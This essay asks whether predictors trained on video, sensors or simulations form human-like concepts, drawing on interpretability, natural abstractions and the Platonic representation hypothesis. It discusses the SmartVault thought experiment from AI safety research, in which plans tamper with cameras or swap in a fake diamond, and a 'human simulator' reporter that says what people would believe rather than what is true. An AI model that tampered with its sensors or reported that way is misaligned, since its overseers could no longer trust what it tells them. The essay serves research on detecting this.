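# Do predictors trained on raw world data learn human-like concepts, as language models may from human text?

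## Predictors, concepts and the problem of translating between them

A predictor is a model trained to forecast data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video, or the next state of a simulated storm. Language models predict text, and researchers often find patterns inside them that match things people have words for. There are two main explanations. One, the argument from human text, is that these models picked up human concepts while learning to imitate human writing. The other, the argument from the structure of the world, is that any good predictor of the same world will learn similar concepts, whatever data it is trained on.

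The two explanations have different implications for predictors trained on raw world data, such as video, sensor logs and physical simulations, without human descriptions or labels. If language models get their concepts from human text, a predictor trained without it could forecast very well and still divide up the world in a way that nobody can put into words. If the concepts come from the world, the predictor should be about as easy to interpret as a language model. A thought experiment from AI safety research shows why this difference matters in practice.

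### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, and the actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owners to work out. So the owners train a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage people rate highest.

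But the search selects for footage of a safe diamond, whether or not the diamond is safe. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Christiano and colleagues think the owners could sensibly install more cameras, but don't want to rely on this because a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there.

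We can expect the predictor to hold the answer because a tampered camera and a working one will sooner or later produce different footage, and something inside an accurate predictor has to account for the difference. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the robber has gone. A predictor that forecasts the rip correctly must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations, although no earlier frame shows it.

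This argument applies only to facts that affect the data. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model "knows" a fact, including that the fact has observable effects and that some feature of the computation lowers the prediction error by tracking it. If the diamond's fate never changed any sensor reading, training would not push the predictor to track it.

### Looking inside a predictor

Real systems already roughly resemble the SmartVault. The video model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video by filling in masked segments. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training target comes from the data itself (here, the masked segment) rather than from human labels. A second, smaller model then learned from a small amount of robot data to predict what happens after a given action, and a planner uses those predictions to control a robot.

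*V-JEPA 2* predicts representations rather than pixels. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a network that encodes an input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera takes images of the living room, and a network turns them into motor commands. Inside the network, the numbers might amount to a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. The floor plan's ontology includes walls and positions but not carpets or family photographs.

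To test whether a representation contains a given property, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the representation. Li and colleagues discuss a simple case from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so the probe only had to look at that neuron. When Radford's team fixed the neuron's value at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. This tested whether the network used the property, which a probe alone can't show because it can detect properties that the rest of the network never uses.

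A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Single neurons often mix several unrelated features, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, which people can then inspect one at a time. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of self-driving models, gives the formula as x ≈ Dz, where x is the list of d numbers inside the network, D is a dictionary of m items, with m larger than d, and z is how much of each item to use, with most entries at zero. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies this tool to GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts weather. GraphCast's raw internal numbers look like noise when plotted on a globe, but the dictionary splits them into maps that people can begin to interpret.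 According to *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), it remains unclear whether weather models in general hold reusable concepts, such as the structure of a tropical cyclone, or rely on scattered correlations that are hard to inspect.

### Two reporters with the same score

The SmartVault's owners could attach a reporter, a component that answers questions in human language from the predictor's internal state. This would be more convenient than using a separate probe for every question. They would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak system operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope it still answers correctly in harder ones.

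Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that could come out of this training. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor's internal state says about the diamond. The human simulator ignores most of that state. It takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. (The terms remain in use for language models, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).)

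Suppose the owners label 10,000 easy cases and make no mistakes. In every case, what a person believes is what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, therefore can't use the scores to distinguish them. The reporters differ only when a person would be wrong, such as when a perfect fake sits on the pedestal. Then the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel a few such fakes as real diamonds during training, the human simulator repeats the mistake and scores higher than the direct translator.

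Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's own model of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method based only on behaviour could still produce a system that imitates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen in real training, and it doesn't cover methods that also use a system's internals.

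The proofs make the large assumption that the people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues state this assumption openly and note that without it, even defining an honest answer is hard, because a question might be about something that the system's model doesn't represent.

### Kinds of mismatch

The SmartVault report is mostly about that gap. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published it, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

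An ontology mismatch can take several forms. The predictor may work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms where people think of solid objects. It may work at a higher level, for instance by forecasting a society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues also describe a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's terms are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and people might not recognise them as abstractions at all. Their tentative examples are rules of thumb about how to reason that are mixed up with beliefs about objects, and a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy.

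They think the deep physical kind of mismatch is unlikely, and that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out if it did occur. They worry most about the messy kind, fundamentally because a messy predictor may have no short translation into human terms. The hints of it they already see in the internals of language models add to this worry, though they also find it plausible that those models mostly use familiar concepts.

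A long translation is a problem because it can make the direct translator more complex than the human simulator, and a training method that favours simple solutions will then favour the human simulator. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and these definitions can keep getting longer as the predictor grows or becomes stranger.

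Christiano and colleagues work through this problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The imaginary people in this universe see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay put. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. Imitating the people requires a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a program that imitates the people is shorter than one that translates for them.

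All this assumes that a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what it is or why there should be one. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so it ought to be possible to translate from the predictor to reality and from there to the human concept.

### A diamond in a thousand cells

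A small example shows what short and long translations look like. Suppose the building is divided into a 10 by 10 by 10 grid of 1,000 cells. For each cell, the predictor stores 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. The diamond is always in exactly one cell, and the vault is a block of 2 by 2 by 2 cells.

"The diamond is in the vault" can then be translated by adding up the eight numbers for the vault's cells, where a total of 1 means yes and 0 means no. "In the vault" is a human-like concept for this predictor, meaning that a distinction inside the model matches one people make closely enough for a short rule to translate between them.

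Finding the rule also takes few labelled examples. Suppose a researcher guesses that the vault is a rectangular block and has one example with the diamond inside it. The researcher can locate each of the block's six faces by repeatedly halving the range of places where it could be. With ten positions along each axis, that takes at most four more examples per face, or 24 altogether.

Now suppose we scramble the code by replacing the 1,000 numbers with 1,000 new ones, each a sum of all the old numbers with its own set of random weights. This loses no information, since anyone who has the weights can solve for the old numbers. A network whose later layers work with the new numbers could make exactly the same forecasts. But the rule for "in the vault" is now a sum of about 1,000 terms with irregular weights. Neighbouring cells are also no longer next to each other in the code, so looking for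 the faces of a block doesn't help. A probe that starts without any hint must determine 1,000 weights, which takes 1,000 labelled examples, one with the diamond in each cell.

Suppose also that people can see into only 600 of the cells. The 600 labels leave 400 degrees of freedom, so for any pattern of answers about the hidden cells, some choice of weights produces that pattern and still gets all 600 visible cases right. One choice is the direct translator. If thieves who reach the hidden cells always leave a fake in the vault, another choice is the human simulator, which answers "in the vault" for all 400.

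### Three tests

The example separates three questions that people can ask about any predictor and any concept:

- Recovery: can any rule get the information out of the representation at all?
- Simplicity: how simple is the rule, and how many labelled examples does it take to find it?
- Unchecked cases: does the rule stay right where people cannot check the answer?

Recovery is the easiest test to pass, and sometimes it is too easy. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether an equally simple rule could read the same property straight from the raw input. If it could, the probe's success reflects the data and shows little about what the network has learned. This is a particular concern with sensor data because, by a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough run of raw readings from a single sensor typically contains the full state of the system behind it.

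A code can also pass the recovery test and still be of little use to a reader with limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. A spy with unlimited computation could decrypt them, so by Claude Shannon's standard measure they contain as much information as the plain text, but any realistic reader can get almost none of it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a permitted family of readers, as I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). H(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any reader in the family can reach when guessing Y blind, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. If Y is whether the diamond is in the vault, and it is there half the time, H(Y) is one bit. A reader who can only add up eight stored numbers gets the whole bit from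 the plain code and next to nothing from the scrambled one.

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how simple its rule is. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, and compared the results with a control task in which each word had a random tag. At one layer, the probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but transmitting all the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself, would take 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took more bits (267 kilobits against 163). A second version of the measure trains the probe on growing portions of the data and gives a better score when the probe predicts well from few labels. Its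 results agreed closely with the first version's, which suggests that having a short rule and being learnable from few labels are much the same property.

The unchecked cases are the hardest to test because people don't have labels for them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deliberately leaves every example of tampering out of its trusted labels. Labeling those examples would require an additional measurement, such as a person looking closely, and the researchers wanted methods that would still work when that measurement had been tampered with too. They also thought it might be too hard to stage examples of tampering and still be sure of the truth. The clearest evidence on this test therefore comes from simulations and games, where the experimenter has a record of the full state and can withhold it from the probe.

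## The argument that language models take their concepts from human text

The argument from human text has four premises:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write.
2. Human concepts shape what people write.
3. The cheapest way to predict such writing is to represent those concepts.
4. A model trained on other data lacks this pressure.

The last premise extends the argument to video models and simulators, but it only removes one reason for them to have human-like concepts. To conclude that they will divide up the world differently from people, we must also assume that nothing else leads them to the concepts people use. If the argument from the structure of the world is right, that assumption is false.

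Alignment researchers discussed the worry in 2022, while looking for ways to read a language model's beliefs from its internal state. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it becomes very good at predicting next year's articles, it must have learned a lot about how events unfold, possibly more than anyone knows. But it might never compute whether a particular English sentence about those events is true, because its predictions don't require it. What it learned would then be like what MuZero learned, a program that plays Go and chess better than any person but has no connection to language. The worry is greater for systems that never learn from human writing, because nothing in their training connects what they learn to what people say.

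The same researchers were fairly hopeful about language models. They saw a chance of between 50% and about 80% that a model somewhat beyond human level would have a simple representation of whether a sentence is true, or that developers could easily get it to have one.

### What predicting text requires

The premise about training is accurate for the longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. Developers then add other stages, including some that reward correct solutions to problems, and the argument doesn't cover those. The first stage rewards the model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. This encourages the model to represent what a person would say about a topic, whether or not it also represents what is true. The human simulator in the SmartVault example needs this kind of knowledge.

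The case that human concepts shape text is strongest for concepts that people had to invent. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that a vocabulary is a collection of abstractions that generations of speakers worked out, and that these are much easier to learn than to reinvent. One of their examples is number words, which hardly anyone could invent alone. People who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities even when everyone around them counts. A system that learns to predict language well therefore learns a compressed model of the world as people experience it.

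Lupyan and colleagues take some of their evidence from people with limited or impaired language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with some reasoning about space and about other people's minds. Adults who lose language after a stroke can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that the brain's language areas show little activity during arithmetic and other nonverbal tasks, and conclude that language serves communication rather than thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that these areas could separate from those used for other thinking as people become expert speakers, and that language could still shape that thinking.

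If they are right, a predictor trained on video is unlikely to learn the concepts of exact numbers or days of the week by itself. It is much more likely to represent solid objects, which affect almost every frame. The argument from human text may therefore hold for some concepts but not others.

Representing concepts is the most efficient way to predict text only if the text is regular enough. Suppose a collection of text covers 100 animals and 50 yes-or-no properties, such as having feathers or laying eggs. A model that memorises every combination has to store 5,000 entries. If the animals fall into five kinds, and animals of the same kind have the same properties, the model can instead store each animal's kind (100 entries) and each kind's properties (250 entries), for a total of 350. It can also fill in the properties of a new animal once it has identified the animal's kind.

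This argument is only about how much the model stores. Pressure to predict using little storage makes it likely that "bird" would pass the recovery test, but the network could still store it in a form as hard to read as the scrambled code for the diamond.

The argument is also weaker for the steps between a model's input and its output. Human concepts shape the words that go in and come out, but a network can compute anything in between. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models would become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or just predicting what a person would say. They didn't measure this, but some useful knowledge may well have no short description in existing words. AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, seems to have learned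 some knowledge of this kind. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from it.

### Comparing language models with a database

One test of the argument is whether language models arrange concepts as people do. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared how concepts are arranged in 21 models and in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. The models are now old, and most are very small by current standards.

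The researchers gave each of 20,000 common English words two sets of coordinates, one from a language model and one from a program that places linked Wikidata entries close together. They reduced the language model's coordinates to the same number of dimensions as Wikidata's, then used 80% of the words to find the transformation Ω that best matched the language model's coordinates to Wikidata's. Ω could only rotate, reflect or uniformly resize the coordinates, and they chose it to minimise ‖ΩM − R‖², where M holds the language model's coordinates and R holds Wikidata's.

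They tested the fit on the remaining 4,000 words. With the best model, a GPT-3 model, over 60% of the words landed where the correct Wikidata entry was among the 50 nearest, compared with 1.25% for random placement. Larger models generally fitted better, although some of the largest did worse under a more flexible fitting method. Words with four or more meanings fitted worse than words with one, as expected when a single point must represent every meaning.

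Because the same rotation has to work for every word, this is some evidence of a short translation between the two maps. The match is loose, though, because the correct item only has to be among the nearest 50 out of 4,000. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that the models partly understand language, but the similarity between the two maps isn't enough to establish that.

### Rating words as people do

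A more detailed comparison found that agreement with people depends heavily on the kind of property. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 properties, and compared the ratings with those from two large surveys of people. Seven properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or torso.

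The models got nearly the same instructions as people and did each task four times. Xu and colleagues calculated how well each run of a model agreed with each person and compared this with how well people agreed with each other. With four models, this gave 28 comparisons for the general properties, 24 for the senses and 20 for movement.

| Kind of property | Comparisons with no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other |
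|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

All six sensory and motor successes were GPT-4's, and it also matched people on all seven general properties. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

They also checked whether the models grouped words as people do. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people find pasta more like noodles than like roses once they consider how it looks and tastes. The decline was less regular on this test. The two OpenAI models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the general properties, but much worse on movement. The two Google models were much worse on both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between them.

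These results fit the argument from human text quite well. If language models get their concepts from writing, they should do best on what people often write about and worst on what people rarely describe. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe the movements involved in everyday concepts, but also that knowledge of these movements may depend on having a body.

The ratings are weaker evidence about what is inside the models. The instructions for the excitement ratings asked how exciting *human beings* think each word is. A good answer shows that the model can predict people's opinions, which a human simulator could do. To find out whether the model uses the same distinctions in its other predictions, researchers would have to examine and change its internal state, as Radford's team did with the sentiment neuron.

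A poor rating doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, either. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, studied Qwen3 models trained only on text. They gave a model the caption of a picture, asked it to imagine seeing the scene, and averaged its internal representations while it wrote a continuation. They then compared these with the representations of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, when it received the picture itself. For each caption i, they found its k nearest neighbours in the language model, N(i), and the k nearest neighbours of the matching picture in the vision model, N′(i). The score is the average share of neighbours the two have in common:

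Align = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

Asking the model to "see" raised this score. Without that cue, the model continued a caption about *nasi goreng Pattaya* (a fried rice dish) mostly by describing where people eat it, and the nearest captions included one about a Sri Lankan lizard. With the cue, the model wrote about rice, omelette and shrimp, and the nearest captions were about other dishes. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the improvement depended on details that suited the scene. The model had evidently learned a good deal from text about how things look, though direct questions may fail to bring that knowledge out.

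### Text also describes the world

All this evidence is ambiguous because people write about the real world. A language model could have a concept of dogs because people use the word "dog", or because dogs resemble each other and text contains enough information about them for any good predictor to learn the concept. We can't tell which explanation is right just by finding the concept in the model.

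Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and that under either one a good language model has a 90% chance of having a concept of dogs. If they then find the concept in a good model, they should multiply their prior odds of 1 to 1 by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.9/0.9, which leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

The match with Wikidata has the same problem. Christiansen and colleagues also tested the models on analogies such as "Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou", in which each city is the capital of the province. A model could learn this relation from how people write about China, but it is also a fact about China, which Wikidata records. Larger models might get closer to Wikidata because they imitate people better or because they have a more accurate picture of the world.

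Even the poor ratings for movement don't show which explanation is right. If writers leave out what the torso does, a text-trained model will lack that information, whether human vocabulary or the structure of the world determines how it organises the rest.

Learning from images may also make models' concepts more human-like, which would count against the view that only human text can do this. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most for properties that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. But GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from text, and the companies didn't disclose enough about their training to rule out other causes, such as size. The similarity that Wang and colleagues found between a text model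 and an image model is also suggestive, and fits earlier reports that the two kinds of model become more alike as they improve. However, captions and photographs both reflect what people find worth recording, which could also explain the similarity.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Lupyan and colleagues write that the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks without language could develop the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but would struggle with analogies, a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. This test would compare the networks' abilities. To find out where concepts come from, researchers would also have to compare the networks' representations and vary the language independently of the world.

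Imagine a simulated world of red and blue objects on a ramp. Some are balls, which roll when pushed, and the others are cubes, which stay where they are. Colour has no effect on how anything moves. Researchers could train three networks of the same design and size on the same events:

- one on video of the ramp, with no words
- one on English descriptions, which use "red", "blue", "ball" and "cube"
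- one on descriptions in an invented language, which has no words for colours or shapes. It calls red cubes and blue balls "dax", and blue cubes and red balls "fep".

The third network is the most informative. Knowing that something is a dax doesn't help predict whether it will roll, but once a description mentions a particular dax rolling, a good predictor should expect the same dax to roll again. Keeping track of which objects are balls would therefore improve the network's predictions, even though its language has no word for them. If a simple probe can find "ball" in this network from a few labelled examples, the events were enough to produce the concept. If the probe finds "dax" easily and "ball" only with difficulty, the vocabulary mattered more than the events.

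Colour would be a useful contrast. The network could infer that a rolling dax is blue, but doing so wouldn't help with its task, so there would be no pressure to represent colour simply. The video network needs colour to predict pixels. If it has short rules for both "ball" and "red", human descriptions weren't necessary for either concept.

The hardest part would be making the comparison fair. Video contains lighting and exact positions that a description leaves out, while a description may state something that a network would need thousands of frames to infer. If the video network lacked a concept, the reason might be only that it predicts less well. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving all three networks the same task, such as forecasting which objects will still be on the ramp a minute later, and comparing their representations at points in training where they do equally well.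 To test concepts such as ownership or promises, researchers would need a more complicated world with people in it, and would have to keep speech and writing out of the footage.

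## The argument that the structure of the world produces the same concepts

According to the argument from the structure of the world, the third network in the ramp experiment should learn the concept of a ball even though its language has no word for one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls his detailed version of this argument the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### What matters far away

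In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away (in space or time, for example) fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that many different kinds of learner will end up using roughly the same ones.

A gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so listing every position and velocity would take about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Almost none of these matter to anything outside the container. The molecules collide so often that tiny differences in their starting positions soon lead to completely different paths, and the details don't help predict how hard the air will push on a piston. The pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n are enough,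 and the law PV = nRT (where R is a constant) gives any one of them from the other three. Heating the sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%, wherever the individual molecules are.

Similarly, *Natural Abstractions* explains that a model of a computer chip's voltages usually predicts its behaviour almost as well as a model of every electron, and that an idealised logic circuit is often good enough too. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* add that small summaries must be available fairly often, or science wouldn't work the way it does.

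Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Take two separate chunks of the gas, with detailed states X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither chunk gives any more information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
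- Redundancy: either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it precisely from any reasonably large chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two chunks. Alice's latent is the temperature, and Bob's can be anything that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's latent must then determine the temperature, because all the information the chunks share has to go through his latent, and the temperature is part of that information. They also proved that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the full state of either chunk as his latent, so the guarantee requires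 that Alice's latent can be determined from either chunk alone.

The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. A learner who represents the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

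This result concerns recovery, one of the three tests. The temperature is a function of Bob's latent, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function can be. Bob could encrypt his latent and it would still determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that account for the dependence between the parts of the world being modeled, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same two parts, and for some parts of the world no natural latent exists.

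### Finding the diamond

Wentworth's plan for the SmartVault is to look for natural abstractions inside the predictor, hoping that these include the objects people recognise. The diamond is a good candidate because its shape and the way it reflects light affect many frames of the video, so a predictor can use its appearance in one frame to predict its appearance in others. For example, a tiny scratch visible early on should still be there later.

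This suggests a way to detect a fake without labelled examples of fakes. Suppose the predictor predicts that a screen will cover the camera and show an imitation of the diamond. If a scratch on the diamond in the early frames would not help it predict the later ones, the "diamond" in the later frames must come from a different source. The method only works if the imitation is imperfect. A screen that replayed old footage would also show the scratch, so the owners would need to find another difference, such as how the image responds to a change in lighting.

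Wentworth also says that an efficient predictor might work out only what the screen will show, without ever computing what happened to the real diamond. Running the predictor's own model of physics forward might reveal what happened to it, but nobody has shown how to do this. Another problem he describes is that his method for calculating natural abstractions produces a single summary that mixes together the diamond, the wall and the lighting, and he had only a rough idea of how to separate them.

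He has nonetheless put a probability of 85% or more on the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He is less sure that human values are natural abstractions, partly because they vary so much between cultures.

### Purposes and senses

One objection is that a summary is useful only for certain questions. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) uses the example of a mass rolling along a frictionless plane, where we ignore the atoms of the plane because they don't affect what we want to know. They would matter to someone studying how the surface wears out. Similarly, an engineer can use pressure and temperature to work out how hard the air in a container will push, but not whether it is safe to breathe.

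A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the composition of the air also matters far away, so it belongs in the full summary. That seems right, but including it makes the summary longer, and learners with different goals may each keep a different part. Wentworth used to assume, based on intuitions from physics, that the summaries would be small, with a few numbers capturing whatever distant parts of a system have in common. He now thinks this may be false in general.

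A learner's concepts also depend on its senses. People who have never come across snow probably have no concept of it. Wentworth accepts this, but thinks they would recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He likewise expects that people could learn the unfamiliar concepts AI systems use, at least until the systems have enough computing power to use concepts that don't fit in a human brain.

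This argument gives only limited reason to expect predictors trained on raw world data to learn human-like concepts. A model of seismometer readings might find the same summaries that any other learner would find in those readings. But people don't perceive the ground through seismometers, so they may have no word for these summaries and no quick way to check a proposed translation.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

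Researchers have looked for convergence by comparing networks trained on different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner should be able to work out what casts them.

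Huh and colleagues had three reasons to expect this. There are fewer representations that work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions. They also worked out how convergence would happen in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Take a learner that has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations a and b will be, up to a constant,

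log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the share of nearby pairs that consist of a and b. If fire and smoke each make up 10% of observations, they would make up 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If the real figure is 8%, their similarity is log 8. It makes no difference whether the learner sees pictures of fire and smoke or reads the words, because replacing each picture with its own word doesn't change how often anything occurs.

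Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and note that touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour. They also say that systems built for one narrow task might not converge. But they found some support for convergence in colour. When they arranged colours by which ones occur together in photographs, the result roughly matched the arrangement in text models, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

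For their main evidence, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether the two models put the same items close together. They measured this by mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Wang and colleagues later used the same measure to test the effect of asking a language model to "see".

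If the models are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, because each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has that probability of also being among its k nearest in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected score is about 0.0098.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. This is about 16 times the chance level, but on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

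### The dispute over the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match, so deeper models had more chances to match well by luck. Some measures also give higher scores to wider models, which use more numbers to represent each input. One such measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only the nearest neighbours.

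To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with random captions and repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated models exceed at most 5% of the time. They then replaced each score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s was below τ. If τ were 0.02, for instance, a score of 0.16 would become about 0.14.

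After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They found much the same with VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, although only its larger versions showed a clear trend.

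Other researchers have questioned the result for CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA score from 0.68 to −0.85. That family had only three sizes, but when the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families they studied, at least when they prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that larger-scale relations between items also converge after correction, while agreement on distances is much weaker. Shi and colleagues reply that this measure of larger-scale relations mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result, so it remains unclear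 how much models agree beyond neighbourhoods.

In April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there are hardly any other cars. In a larger set, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption that mentions the same model of car. They tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and gradually adding more pictures and captions as possible neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in each model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

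Two models could reach the original score by agreeing only on broad categories. Suppose 1,024 pictures fall into 16 categories of 64, and the models share these categories but nothing else. Each model's ten nearest neighbours for a picture are then a random draw from the other 63 in its category, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16, which is the score Huh and colleagues reported. With 15 million pictures in the same 16 categories, the expected overlap would be only about 0.00001. The measured score was higher, but Koepke and colleagues say that most of the matches they saw in the larger sets were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of one picture.

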